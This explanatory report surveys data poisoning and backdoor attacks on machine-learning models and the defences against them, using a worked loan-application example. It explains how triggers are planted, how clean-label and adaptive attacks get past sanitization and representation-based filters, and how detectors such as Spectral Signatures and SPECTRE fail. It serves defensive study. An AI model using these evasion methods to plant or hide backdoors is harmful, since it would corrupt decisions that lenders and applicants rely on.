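# Defences against data poisoning and backdoors in machine learning: how they work, how they are tested, and what carries over to tabular business data

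## How poisoning and backdoors work, and where a defender can act

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. For example, a lender that wants to predict which borrowers will repay collects old applications with their outcomes, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. Someone who can change or add some of the applications can therefore alter what the model learns without access to the model itself. One possible result is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the input, while the model behaves normally on everything else.

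The first poisoning attacks were against software that wrote signatures for computer worms, in 2006, and spam filters, in 2008, according to the classification of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Backdoor attacks began with images. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, dates the first of these attacks to 2017 and the first countermeasures to 2018.

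Suppose a lender has a table of 30,000 past loan applications. Each row is one record, meaning a training example with its label, which is either "repaid" or "defaulted". The data is tabular, with columns that mix numbers (income, amount, repayment term) and categories (loan purpose, housing status). The lender may train gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and that businesses widely use on tables. Or it may train a neural network, which turns each application into a list of numbers, called its internal representation, just before the final decision. With either model, the lender lends to the applicants it predicts will repay. An attacker controls 300 of the records, and the rest are genuine.

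### What the attacker may want

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning by its aim. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. In the loan table, a crude way to do this is to swap the labels on the 300 records, so that good borrowers appear as defaulters and vice versa. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer for one or a few chosen inputs. For example, the attacker might alter training records so that the model gets a particular future loan application wrong. The attacker doesn't change the application itself, and the model treats nearly all other applicants as before.

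The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor. The attacker needs a trigger, the pattern that activates the hidden rule, and a target class, the answer the model should then give. In an image, the trigger might be a small sticker. In the loan table, it is a valid but rare combination of a loan purpose, a repayment term and a housing status that are each common. The target class is "repaid". The attacker writes the combination into the 300 records and makes sure they are all labelled "repaid". Hardly any genuine record has this combination, so a model that learns the rule "this combination means repaid" fits the 300 records better and the other records almost equally well. Whether 300 records are enough depends on the model and the trigger. If they are, an applicant who is unlikely to repay gets the loan by entering this combination on the form.

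The attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. With only two outcomes, this rate can overstate the attack's effect, because the model would have put many of those applicants in the "repaid" class anyway. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. The attacker wants both figures to be high. The usual check on a new model, its accuracy on applications that the lender kept out of training, therefore reveals little about a backdoor, because those applications almost never contain the trigger.

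A backdoor also requires more of the attacker than the other two aims do. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. The attacker needs the first to plant the rule and the second to use it. In lending, controlling the inputs looks easy because applicants fill in their own forms, but they cannot set some columns, such as a credit bureau score or the lender's own record of missed payments. A trigger that relied on those columns would be of little use to an ordinary applicant.

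### How much the attacker changes, and how much the attacker knows

The poisoning rate is the share of training records that the attacker has changed or added. For *M* poisoned records among *N* in total, it is *M*/*N*, here 300/30,000, or 1%. Definitions of a low rate vary. Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10% as small, which in the loan table would be up to 3,000 tampered applications.

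The labels of the poisoned records matter at least as much as their number. In a dirty-label attack, the labels are false. For example, the attacker takes the records of 300 applicants who defaulted, adds the trigger and changes the outcome to "repaid". The other columns still point to default, so a defender can search for records whose labels conflict with the rest of their data. In a clean-label attack, the labels are correct. The attacker takes the records of 300 applicants who repaid and changes only the trigger columns.

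A clean-label attack leaves less for the defender to detect, but the model is also less likely to learn the trigger, because the remaining columns already explain why these people repaid. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how attackers on image models get round this by first distorting the poisoned images so that their true content is harder to learn, which makes the model rely on the trigger instead. Clean-label attacks are to be expected wherever someone other than the attacker assigns the labels. A lender usually takes its labels from its own repayment ledger, so an outsider who supplies only the columns would probably have to work with true labels. Such an attack would be hard to stop if *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) is right that most training-time defences remain largely ineffective against clean-label and other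 stealthy attacks.

An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack against it. Goldblum and colleagues give an example involving filters that discard records lying far from all the others. Attackers placed their poisoned records close to one another so that they no longer looked isolated. Adaptive attackers are a concern for most defences in this field because few come with a proof. NIST describes many advances in countermeasures as empirical and limited. Developers adopt them because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

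### Who is in a position to do it

Goldblum and colleagues observe that people who build datasets often accept data from outsiders, whom computer security ordinarily tries to keep out. An outsider can leave corrupted material on the web for someone to collect, or send it directly to a system that gathers data from its users. Their examples of such systems are chatbots, spam filters and databases of user profiles.

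A lender's customers are among the people who send data directly. Each controls the columns on one application and can obtain the label "repaid" by repaying. Supplying 300 records would take a group of people or a set of false identities, and some patience. Regular retraining helps such attackers. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of two decades of the field, that modern systems keep retraining on logs and user feedback, which creates repeated chances to add corrupted data.

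A data supplier, such as a firm that sells the lender extra columns or a portfolio of another bank's old loans, can alter many records at once. A firm that supplies a portfolio can also alter the labels. An insider can change rows, labels or the training code. NIST lists control of the source code as a separate capability from control of the data. An insider may also know exactly which checks the lender runs, which makes an insider the most likely adaptive attacker.

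The provider of a pretrained model can plant a backdoor without the lender's records. Many organisations download a pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on their own data. Others hand the entire training job to a contractor. Cinà and colleagues note that indiscriminate poisoning makes no sense for a dishonest contractor, because the customer will measure the model's accuracy and reject a bad one. A backdoored model passes that test. The provider may also edit the model's weights, the numbers set during training, without poisoning any data. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, warn that such tampering may leave no clear sign in the training data, so cleaning the data does nothing against it.

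Fine-tuning a pretrained model may not remove a backdoor. Goldblum and colleagues reported in 2020 that fine-tuning a whole network practically eliminated the basic kind of backdoor, but retraining only the last layer did not. Tekeste and colleagues cite later attacks that survived both fine-tuning and the removal of parts of the network. A lender that trains gradient-boosted trees from scratch on its own table mostly avoids inheriting a backdoor this way, but it still has to guard against the supplier, the insider and the customer.

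It is hard to tell how often these attacks happen. Goldblum and colleagues cite a survey in which organisations feared data poisoning significantly more than other attacks on machine learning. Cinà and colleagues state that poisoning already occurs in practice. Their cases include Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users, a manipulated auto-complete function in search engines, and a group that corrupted image search results with mislabelled pictures. These were public systems that learned from anyone who took part, and none of the cases is a backdoor. There is less evidence for ordinary business models. O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* puts data poisoning first among the plausible attacks on linear and tree-based models at a typical organisation, but its list comes from brainstorming, not from recorded incidents.

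### From kinds of threat to stages of defence

*Machine Learning Security*, a widely cited survey by Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020), divides the security problems of machine learning into five categories: training-set poisoning, training-set backdoors, adversarial examples, model theft, and recovery of sensitive training data. An adversarial example is an input that someone alters slightly to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. In the loan case, an applicant might find that rounding a figure down changes the decision. Model theft means copying the lender's model by sending it many applications and recording the answers, and recovery of training data means extracting facts about past borrowers from the finished model. The survey analyses attacks and defences from training to testing and suggests ways to evaluate security.

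*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, includes four of the five categories. The missing one is backdoors, which had become a separate category by 2020.

Surveys still differ on whether a backdoor is a form of poisoning. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) separates the two, as Xue and colleagues do, and uses "poisoning" for attacks that reduce accuracy. Cinà and colleagues and NIST use the word for any tampering with training data and treat the backdoor as one of its aims. This wider sense is more convenient. The difference matters when reading the literature on defences, because a paper that reports success "against poisoning" may have measured only how much accuracy the defence preserved, without testing it against a backdoor.

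Later surveys shifted attention from the kind of attack to the defender's position. Goldblum and colleagues group defences into those that detect poisoned records or models, those that repair a model after training, and those that change the training to keep the poison from affecting the model. Cinà and colleagues also consider what a defender must have, and they list four assets: the training data, a separate clean set of records, control of the training procedure, and the model's parameters (its weights). The clean set, which other authors call trusted data, is a small number of records that the defender knows to be unpoisoned. The lender might obtain it by having staff check a few hundred old applications against the original documents. Cinà and colleagues match these assets to six families of defence: cleaning the training data, robust training, inspecting the model, cleaning the model,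 reconstructing the trigger, and filtering inputs once the model is in service.

*Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) groups defences mainly by stage of the model's life cycle (pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference) and states what a defence takes in and returns at each stage. A pre-training defence takes a dataset and returns a cleaned dataset and a set of suspicious records. A post-training defence takes a model, with or without some reserved clean data, and returns a verdict on the model or a repaired version of it. The deployment stage concerns attackers who tamper with the weights of a model already installed on a device, which is not data poisoning, so only the other four stages are relevant here.

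Surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly keep this order but draw the boundaries between stages differently. Abad and colleagues use three stages and record separately whether a defence runs while the model is in service. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also uses three, and Tekeste and colleagues use four, beginning with data collection. Abbasi and colleagues prefer several independent axes, including the point at which the attacker strikes, the type of trigger, the treatment of labels and the defender's access, because a defence may work for one combination and fail for another. For example, a data filter that catches visible patches with false labels does not protect against edited weights.

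The boundaries between these stages are not always clear. One well-known method, STRIP, blends a suspect input with several harmless ones and flags it if the model's answer rarely changes. Tekeste and colleagues classify it as a data-collection defence, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* classifies it as a post-training defence, and Goldblum and colleagues present it as a way to catch triggers in deployed models. The label "before training" can also mislead. Some of the best-known filters in that group look for poisoned records in a network's internal representations, so the defender must first train a network on the suspect data. These filters run before the final training but require at least one extra training run.

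Research effort is very uneven across the stages. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the defences in their collection work after training and 33% work during it, while pre-training defences and hybrids that combine stages together make up less than 5%. Some of this imbalance may reflect how the reviewers defined the stages. They call post-training the worst case for a defender, since it assumes that the attack has already succeeded, and they argue that concentrating on it neglects more effective stages. Their criticism is especially relevant to the lender because, unlike a company that downloads a finished network, it has its own table and training run and can act at every stage, including before training, where the least research has been published.

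The table shows how the four stages relate to the four assets that Cinà and colleagues name. Each entry describes what usually applies, but some methods differ.

| Stage | What the defender does | Training data | Control of training | Model weights | Trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Removes or corrects suspicious records | Needed | Only for filters that train a trial model first | Only those of the trial model | Needed by some filters |
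| During training | Trains so that a few bad records have little influence | Needed | Needed | Available through control of training | Optional |
| After training | Examines the finished model for a backdoor, or repairs it | Not needed | Not needed | Usually needed | Usually a small set |
| In use | Rejects or corrects suspicious inputs | Not needed | Not needed | Needed by some methods; others use only the model's answers | Often a few records |

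## Removing suspicious records before training

A lender that owns its table can first look for records that seem out of place, drop or correct them, and train on the rest. Researchers call this data sanitization. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) explains the intuition that poisoned records that look like genuine ones should hardly change what the model learns, so the attacker has to add records that look different. The filters in this section check a record's column values and label. They don't need a neural network's internal representations, as some other filters do, so a lender that trains gradient-boosted trees can use them too.

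### Distance from the class centre

The sphere filter, as Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) define it in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measures how far a record lies from the average record with the same label. With five columns, it keeps a record *x* if

√((*x*₁ − *c*₁)² + … + (*x*₅ − *c*₅)²) ≤ *r*

Here *c* is the centre of the record's class (the average of each column), and *r* is a radius that the defender sets so that a chosen share of the class falls outside it.

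Suppose the lender expresses income and loan amount in standard deviations above or below the average for borrowers who repaid, so that neither column outweighs the others. Three more columns record whether the loan has a 60-month term, whether it is for home improvement and whether the borrower is a tenant, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Among borrowers who repaid, 40% took the 60-month term, 30% borrowed for home improvement and 40% rent, so the centre of the "repaid" class is (0, 0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4). Assume that a radius of 2.6 excludes the farthest 5%. The attacker's trigger is a 1 in all three yes/no columns, which is rare because few tenants pay to improve a landlord's property.

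| Record, labelled "repaid" | Income | Amount | 60 months | Home improvement | Tenant | Distance | Sphere filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary borrower | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | Keeps |
| Genuine high earner | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.23 | Removes |
| Clumsy fake | −1.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.17 | Removes |
| Backdoor record | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.31 | Keeps |

For the backdoor record, the sum under the root is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.36 = 1.71, which gives a distance of 1.31, about half the radius. The filter adds each column's contribution separately, so it cannot detect that three common values form a rare combination. Whatever their values, the three trigger columns can add at most 1.21 to the sum, and the limit is 6.76. Meanwhile, the filter removes a genuine high earner's record from the lender's training data.

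The slab filter measures records only along the line joining the two class centres, on the theory that this direction is the one that matters for the decision. It keeps a record if |(*x* − *c*) · (*c* − *c*′)| ≤ *s*, where *c*′ is the centre of the other class, *s* is a threshold, and the dot means multiplying column by column and adding up. If the "defaulted" centre is (−0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5), the ordinary borrower scores 0.58 and the backdoor record 0.62, which is too close for any sensible threshold to separate them. The home-improvement column does not affect the score because it has the same average in both classes.

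### Labels that disagree with the neighbours

A poisoned record with ordinary values can still be detected if its label is false. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) compare each record's label with those of its *k* nearest neighbours. If the share of neighbours with the most common label reaches a threshold *η*, between 0.5 and 1, the record receives that label. Other versions of the check delete the record instead of relabelling it.

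Relabelling was tested on breast-cancer diagnoses, spam, and handwritten ones and sevens, with a linear classifier trained on only 100 records each time. The attacker flipped the labels that would do the most damage. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error rate rose by factors of 2.8 (cancer), 4.5 (spam) and 6.0 (digits). Relabelling brought it close to its level on clean data in all three cases, but slightly increased the error when there was no attack. The defender also needs some trusted data to choose *k*.

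The check may work less well on loan data. Paudice and colleagues expect it to relabel some genuine records where the classes overlap, but to affect both classes about equally. If nine borrowers in ten repay, most genuine defaulters probably have mostly repaying neighbours. With the threshold *η* at 0.5, the check would relabel many of them as "repaid" and so remove the cases the lender most needs to learn from. A higher threshold would relabel fewer of them, but it would also leave more flipped labels in place. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) adds that relabelling doesn't scale well to large datasets or ones with very many columns.

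### Testing what each record does to accuracy

Reject on Negative Impact judges a record by how training on it changes the model's errors, rather than by its contents. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, devised it for SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from its users' mail. For each incoming email, they drew 20 training emails and 50 validation emails from an existing pool. They trained the filter once with the new email and once without it, and counted the change in errors on the 50 validation emails. They averaged the change over five such trials and rejected the email if it did significant harm. The comparison is meaningful only if the pool is clean, so Koh and colleagues list the method among those that need trusted data.

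In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails full of ordinary words so that the filter learns to treat legitimate mail as spam. The defence caught every such email in testing, with no false alarms. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while harmless spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cut-off between these figures was enough to separate them. The experiment was small, with 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the attack.

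The method failed against a focused attack, which aims to block a particular email the victim will receive later, such as a competitor's bid. Nelson and colleagues explain that because the attack targets a future message, the harm may not show in the emails already available.

The method needs tiny training sets because one record can visibly change a model trained on 20 emails, but will almost never do so for a model trained on 30,000 loans. But using such small sets means many training runs. Five trials for each of 30,000 loans would take at least 150,000 runs, each on a handful of records, and Paudice and colleagues note that the method scales poorly.

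### How much damage gets past a filter

Testing a filter against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore tried to bound the damage from any attack that must pass a given filter. Their attacker knows the defence and the clean data, and adds poisoned records whose number is a fraction *ε* of the number of clean ones. The defender filters the data, then trains a linear classifier, which classifies each record by a weighted sum of its columns.

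Every poisoned record that survives must lie in the region the filter allows. For a given model, the attacker can therefore do no better than to put all the poison at the allowed point that the model fits worst. Writing "loss" for how badly the model fits a record, this gives

*U* = (average loss on clean records) + *ε* × (highest loss at any allowed point)

An algorithm alternates between finding the worst point and adjusting the model to it, which pushes *U* down. The lowest *U* it reaches is an approximate upper bound on the loss that any attack can cause. The points it collects along the way form an actual attack, so the loss they cause is known to be possible. When that loss is close to the upper bound, there is little room for a stronger attack.

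The ceiling depends on the model doing about as well on new data as on its training data, and on the filter keeping the genuine records that matter. The mathematics also requires a convex loss, one with no false minima where training could get stuck. That excludes neural networks, and gradient-boosted trees do not fit the framework either. Because the calculation needs the clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a way to assess a defence at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed model.

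"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" first tests the sphere and slab filters using the true class centres, which no real defender has. On two image tasks, telling handwritten ones from sevens (MNIST-1-7) and dogs from fish (Dogfish), none of the attacks tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. The certified ceilings on the error were 7% and 10%. On IMDB reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The review data has 89,527 columns, one per word, and most are irrelevant to whether a review is positive, which gives an attacker many ways to make poison that passes the filter.

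In practice, a defender computes the centres from the whole table, including any poisoned records. With up to 5% poison, the two image tasks remained certifiably safe. At 30%, the error reached 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish, because the poisoned records shifted the centres and turned the slab so that they passed the filter. Computing the centres from a clean starting set avoids this, and *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes that the defender has one.

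Koh and colleagues then built attacks to pass five filters, all fitted to the poisoned data. Besides sphere and slab, the filters used the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, the loss under a model trained on all the data, and a test for records that depart from the main patterns of variation. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, and the attacker could add at most 3%. Even against whichever filter stopped each attack best, the error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron spam, from 12% to 29% on IMDB and from 1% to 8% on Dogfish. It barely changed on MNIST-1-7.

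The attacker clusters the poisoned records to defeat filters that look for isolated ones. Filters based on class averages are harder to fool this way, since 3% of the data can't shift an average far. To get past these filters, the attacker also searches the region they allow for the most harmful positions.

None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters, so earlier reports of success may reflect attackers who ignored the defence. Their own attacker knows a lot, including the test data and the training method. When the defender used a different loss function or training algorithm from the one the attacker expected, the loss filter cut the damage considerably. They nevertheless conclude that simple sanitization fails, and *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) dismisses the sphere and slab filters as not viable. That seems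 too sweeping given the results on MNIST-1-7, where the classes are well separated. A loan table falls somewhere between these cases because it has tens of columns rather than tens of thousands, but borrowers who repay and borrowers who default overlap heavily.

### Why a backdoor can pass

All of these error rates are averages over ordinary inputs. A backdoor barely changes a model's error rate on such inputs, so even a very low upper bound on the damage would not rule out a backdoor.

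The filters might achieve little in the loan example. The attacker's 300 records have ordinary values. If a sphere filter that removes 5% of each class treats them like any others, it removes about 15 and leaves 285 from which the model can learn the rule. A neighbour check may catch more of them if the attack is dirty-label. But the 300 records also share values in three columns and a label, and where they are each other's nearest neighbours, their false labels match and the check doesn't flag them. A clean-label attack has no false labels for the check to detect.

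Reject on Negative Impact has the same difficulty with a backdoor as with the focused attack. If one of the 300 records is removed, the model can still learn the same rule from the other 299. Even removing all of them would hardly change accuracy on the validation records. General-purpose outlier detectors do no better in the one test on tabular data available for this report. In *CatBack* (2025), an attack on tabular data, a popular detector called Isolation Forest found none of the poisoned rows.

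### Where filters still help

Filters remain useful against careless attackers. The clumsy fake in the loan table fails the sphere test, and a neighbour check can correct crudely swapped labels. Koh and colleagues found that an attacker who could only flip labels did far less damage against their filters than one who could also choose the column values.

A filter can also work very well against an attack that the defender already understands. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, studied an attack that lowers accuracy using poisoned records clustered near the centre of the opposite class. Contrary to the usual approach, they flagged records that were suspiciously close to their neighbours. Two of their four filters separated poisoned from genuine images without error on both datasets. But they designed the filters around this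 one attack, and an attacker who spread the records out would remove the signal.

Label checks can also stop some backdoors. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, defended against an attack that flips 3% of the labels in a set of 50,000 images without changing any image. The attacker picks the flips so that the model learns to respond to a trigger that no training image contains. Their best filter compares each image with the centres of all the classes and flags it if another class fits better than the one it is labelled with. For trucks that the attacker wanted classified as deer, deleting 6% of the images cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. For dogs and cats, which look more alike, the rate fell only from 94.7% to 24.3%.

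The choice of features for measuring distance made the biggest difference to the filter. Dey and Islam took image features from a public network that had not been trained on the labels. In the dog-and-cat case, a neighbour check using these features ranked a flipped record as more suspicious than a correct one 97% of the time. With features from a model trained on the poisoned labels, the figure was 55%, barely better than guessing. A lender's raw columns have not been fitted to the labels either, which is a point in favour of simple filters on tables.

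The filters' ranking reversed when an adaptive attacker chose flips to evade the class-centre filter. That filter caught 1.4% of the flips, while the cruder neighbour check caught 58.5%. Catching more flips did not necessarily make the model safer. In another test against an adaptive attacker, one filter caught 45% of the flips and another caught 28%, but the attack success rates after retraining differed by only about two percentage points.

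*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) detects clean-label attacks by scoring each record on its similarity to a small set that an expert has verified, some as clean and some as poisoned. Against three attacks that each target a single image, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images while discarding less than 2% of the data. It needs some confirmed poisoned records, which a lender that has never caught an attacker won't have.

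Trusted data can also contain poisoned records that reviewers missed. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. The same research found that five defences built on trusted data failed even when less than 1% of that data was poisoned. Loan records may be even harder to vet, because a poisoned record with a correct label can be true in every column. For example, it might describe a real tenant who took out a 60-month home-improvement loan and repaid it. Staff who check that record against the original documents will find nothing wrong and add it to the trusted set.

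## Finding poisoned records through a network's internal representations

A network that has learned a backdoor from poisoned loan records may represent those records differently from genuine ones, even if every value in them is true and their columns look alike. It predicts "repaid" for a poisoned record mainly because of the trigger, but bases the same prediction for a genuine borrower on the rest of the application.

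Several well-known filters look for this difference. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, extracts its internal representation of every record, and looks within each class for a group whose representations differ from the rest. The defender then removes that group and retrains the network. Most of these filters need no trusted data, but a lender that uses gradient-boosted trees would have to train a network just for this check.

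### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poisoned records.
2. For each class, take the internal representation *r*ᵢ of every record and subtract the class average *r̄*.
3. Find the direction *v* along which these centred vectors vary most (their top singular vector, with length 1).
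4. Give each record the score *τ*ᵢ = ((*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) · *v*)², which is its squared distance from the average along *v*.
5. Remove the records with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned records.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

Suppose that 27,000 of the lender's 30,000 records have the label "repaid", including the 300 poisoned ones. Suppose also that the representations of the poisoned and genuine records each have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that the centres of the two groups are 10 units apart. The poisoned records raise the variance along the line between the centres from 1 to about 2.1, but it stays at 1 in all directions perpendicular to that line. The filter therefore uses that line as *v*. Poisoned records score about 100 on average and genuine ones about 1.

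Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates nearly all the records correctly if the squared distance between the two centres is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*, where *σ*² is an upper limit on the variance within either group and *ε* is the poisoned share of the class. If 300 of a class's 27,000 records are poisoned, the centres would have to be about 23 standard deviations apart to meet this condition. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, so a smaller distance may be enough in practice, but a smaller share of poison requires a larger distance.

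The margin of 1.5 in step 5 means that the lender also removes genuine records. If the lender assumes 300 poisoned records, it removes 450 from the "repaid" class, and at least 150 of them are genuine. The published algorithm also treats every class the same way, because the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose. The lender would therefore remove another 450 records from the "defaulted" class, all of them genuine. In total, at least 600 of the 900 removed records would be genuine, and the lender would lose 15% of its 3,000 defaults.

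Losing genuine records did little harm in the original 2018 tests. Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten equal classes, and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The filter usually removed all or nearly all of them, and accuracy on clean images stayed above 92%. In the worst case they list, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. The same procedure failed on the raw pixels because the trigger's signal was too faint. A network strengthens that signal during training because the trigger is a good predictor of the label.

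### Splitting each class in two

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) splits the records of each class into two groups instead of scoring them one by one. Activation Clustering first reduces each record's internal representation to about ten numbers. A standard algorithm, *k*-means, then forms the two groups so that each record is close to the centre of its own group.

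Because *k*-means always produces two groups, the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues suggest three checks. The simplest is to compare the groups' sizes. In their tests, clean classes split roughly in half, or 70/30 at worst, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85/15. The second is the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the two groups separate. The third, and most reliable, was to train a new network without the suspect group and then use it to classify that group. If it gives most of those records a different label from the one they carry, the group is probably poisoned.

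This last check depends on the poisoned records having false labels. In a clean-label attack on the loan table, the poisoned records describe people who really did repay, so the new network would probably predict "repaid" for them, and the check would wrongly mark the group as clean. Like the neighbour check on raw columns, this check could also raise false alarms where the classes overlap.

In the 2018 tests, the clustering separated poisoned from genuine records almost perfectly on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. It also worked when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class. They suggest that a network does not need to learn differences within a class, so natural variety within it does not form strong clusters. This would help a lender whose good borrowers are a mixed group. But the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the target class in these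 tests, compared with about 1% in the loan table. With so few poisoned records, *k*-means may well split the class along an ordinary difference between borrowers.

When the clusters separate, a person can inspect them. In the film reviews, the attacker had added the same made-up word to positive reviews and labelled them negative. That word appeared in a summary of the most typical words in the smaller cluster. A lender could compare the two groups column by column and might notice that one consists almost entirely of tenants with 60-month home-improvement loans.

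### Weaker and more varied triggers

Spectral Signatures can fail if the records vary more in some other direction than in the one that separates poisoned records from genuine ones. In the loan example, suppose the variance between large and small loans were 4 instead of 1. This is more than the variance of 2.1 along the line to the poisoned group, so the filter would use the wrong direction and remove the records of borrowers with unusually large or small loans.

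*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by rescaling the representations so that genuine records vary equally in every direction, a step known as whitening. The variance between large and small loans falls to 1, and the poisoned group stands out again. Because the defender must estimate the genuine variation from data that includes the poison, SPECTRE uses robust statistics, which are estimates that a small share of bad records cannot shift far. These estimates need many records per dimension, so the method first reduces the representation to fewer dimensions, which it chooses automatically. Its final score accounts for several directions at once, in case the attacker has used several triggers.

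In the original experiments, 250 poisoned images with a one-pixel trigger gave an attack success rate of 89%, which fell to 88% after Spectral Signatures and 0.1% after SPECTRE. With 125 poisoned images, Spectral Signatures raised the rate from 63% to 83%, because it removed clean images and left the poison in place. Much of SPECTRE's advantage came from its robust estimates. In a test with three different triggers, it found 123 of the 125 poisoned images, but only 37 when Hayase and colleagues replaced the robust estimates with ordinary ones.

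SPECTRE also identifies the target class before it removes anything, and it was correct in every test where the undefended attack succeeded more than a third of the time. If it identified the right class in the loan table, the lender would lose 450 records instead of 900, but would still have to guess how many are poisoned.

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) addresses attacks in which every poisoned input has its own trigger. These triggers do not necessarily shift all the representations in the same direction, so methods that compare averages lose much of their signal. SPECTRE's robust estimates are also guaranteed only if the genuine data follows a bell curve, and about 60% of the features that Ma and colleagues tested did not.

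Beatrix detects poisoned inputs by checking how their features occur together. It multiplies pairs of features in the representation, as well as powers of them, and collects the products in a table called a Gram matrix. Two features may each have ordinary values but rarely be high together, and a product reveals this where an average would not. The defender learns the normal range of these products for each class from a small set of trusted data, then flags inputs that fall far outside it. Against triggers that varied from input to input, Beatrix reached an F1 score of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. (F1 combines the share of poisoned inputs found with the share of flagged inputs that are poisoned.) Ma and colleagues designed it to check inputs to a model in service, so it is not a direct replacement for the other filters.

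### When poisoned records do not stand apart

All four methods assume that poisoned and clean records separate somewhere in the network's representation space. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an early exception, an attack whose poisoned images do not show the trigger. When Spectral Signatures was tested against it, with the class to search already known and 135 flags allowed for 100 poisoned images, it found none of them for most pairs of classes.

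*Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) presents an attack designed to break the assumption. The attacker controls the training as well as the data, and trains the network to give poisoned and clean records similar representations. Filters that look for outliers among the representations fail against this kind of attack because the poisoned records don't stand out. In the lender's case, the attacker would be a dishonest contractor.

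Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) achieved something similar by changing only the data, in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Some of their records carry the trigger but keep their true labels, so the network has to weigh the trigger together with the rest of the record. The triggers in the training data are also weaker and more varied than the one the attacker uses later. One version of the attack blends a faint pattern into the image, and the other adds small patches.

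The table shows the share of the attacker's 150 mislabelled poisoned images that each filter removed from CIFAR-10. SCAn, a related filter, tests whether two bell-curve groups describe a class better than one.

| Filter | Ordinary patch | Clean-label attack | Adaptive blend | Adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 98% | 94% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation Clustering | 100% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
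| SCAn | 99% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |

After filtering and retraining, the attack success rate was 62–78% for the blended trigger and 93–98% for the patches. But even without a defence, the blended version succeeded less often than an ordinary blended attack (77% against 89%). When Qi and colleagues raised the number of mislabelled images to 1,000, the filters became much better at finding them. The poisoned and clean groups also never merged completely, so someone who already knew which images were poisoned could still draw a line that partly separated them.

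The older filters did much better against these two attacks in more recent tests. In *RPP* (2026), which proposes a detector for datasets with unequal class sizes, Spectral Signatures found 84–86% of the poisoned records and Activation Clustering found 88–92%. A higher poisoning rate might explain the difference, but other settings could matter too. The same filters found only 12% and 9% of the poison from Narcissus, a clean-label attack. Another detector, ASSET, found 92% of that poison but only 56% of the adaptive patches.

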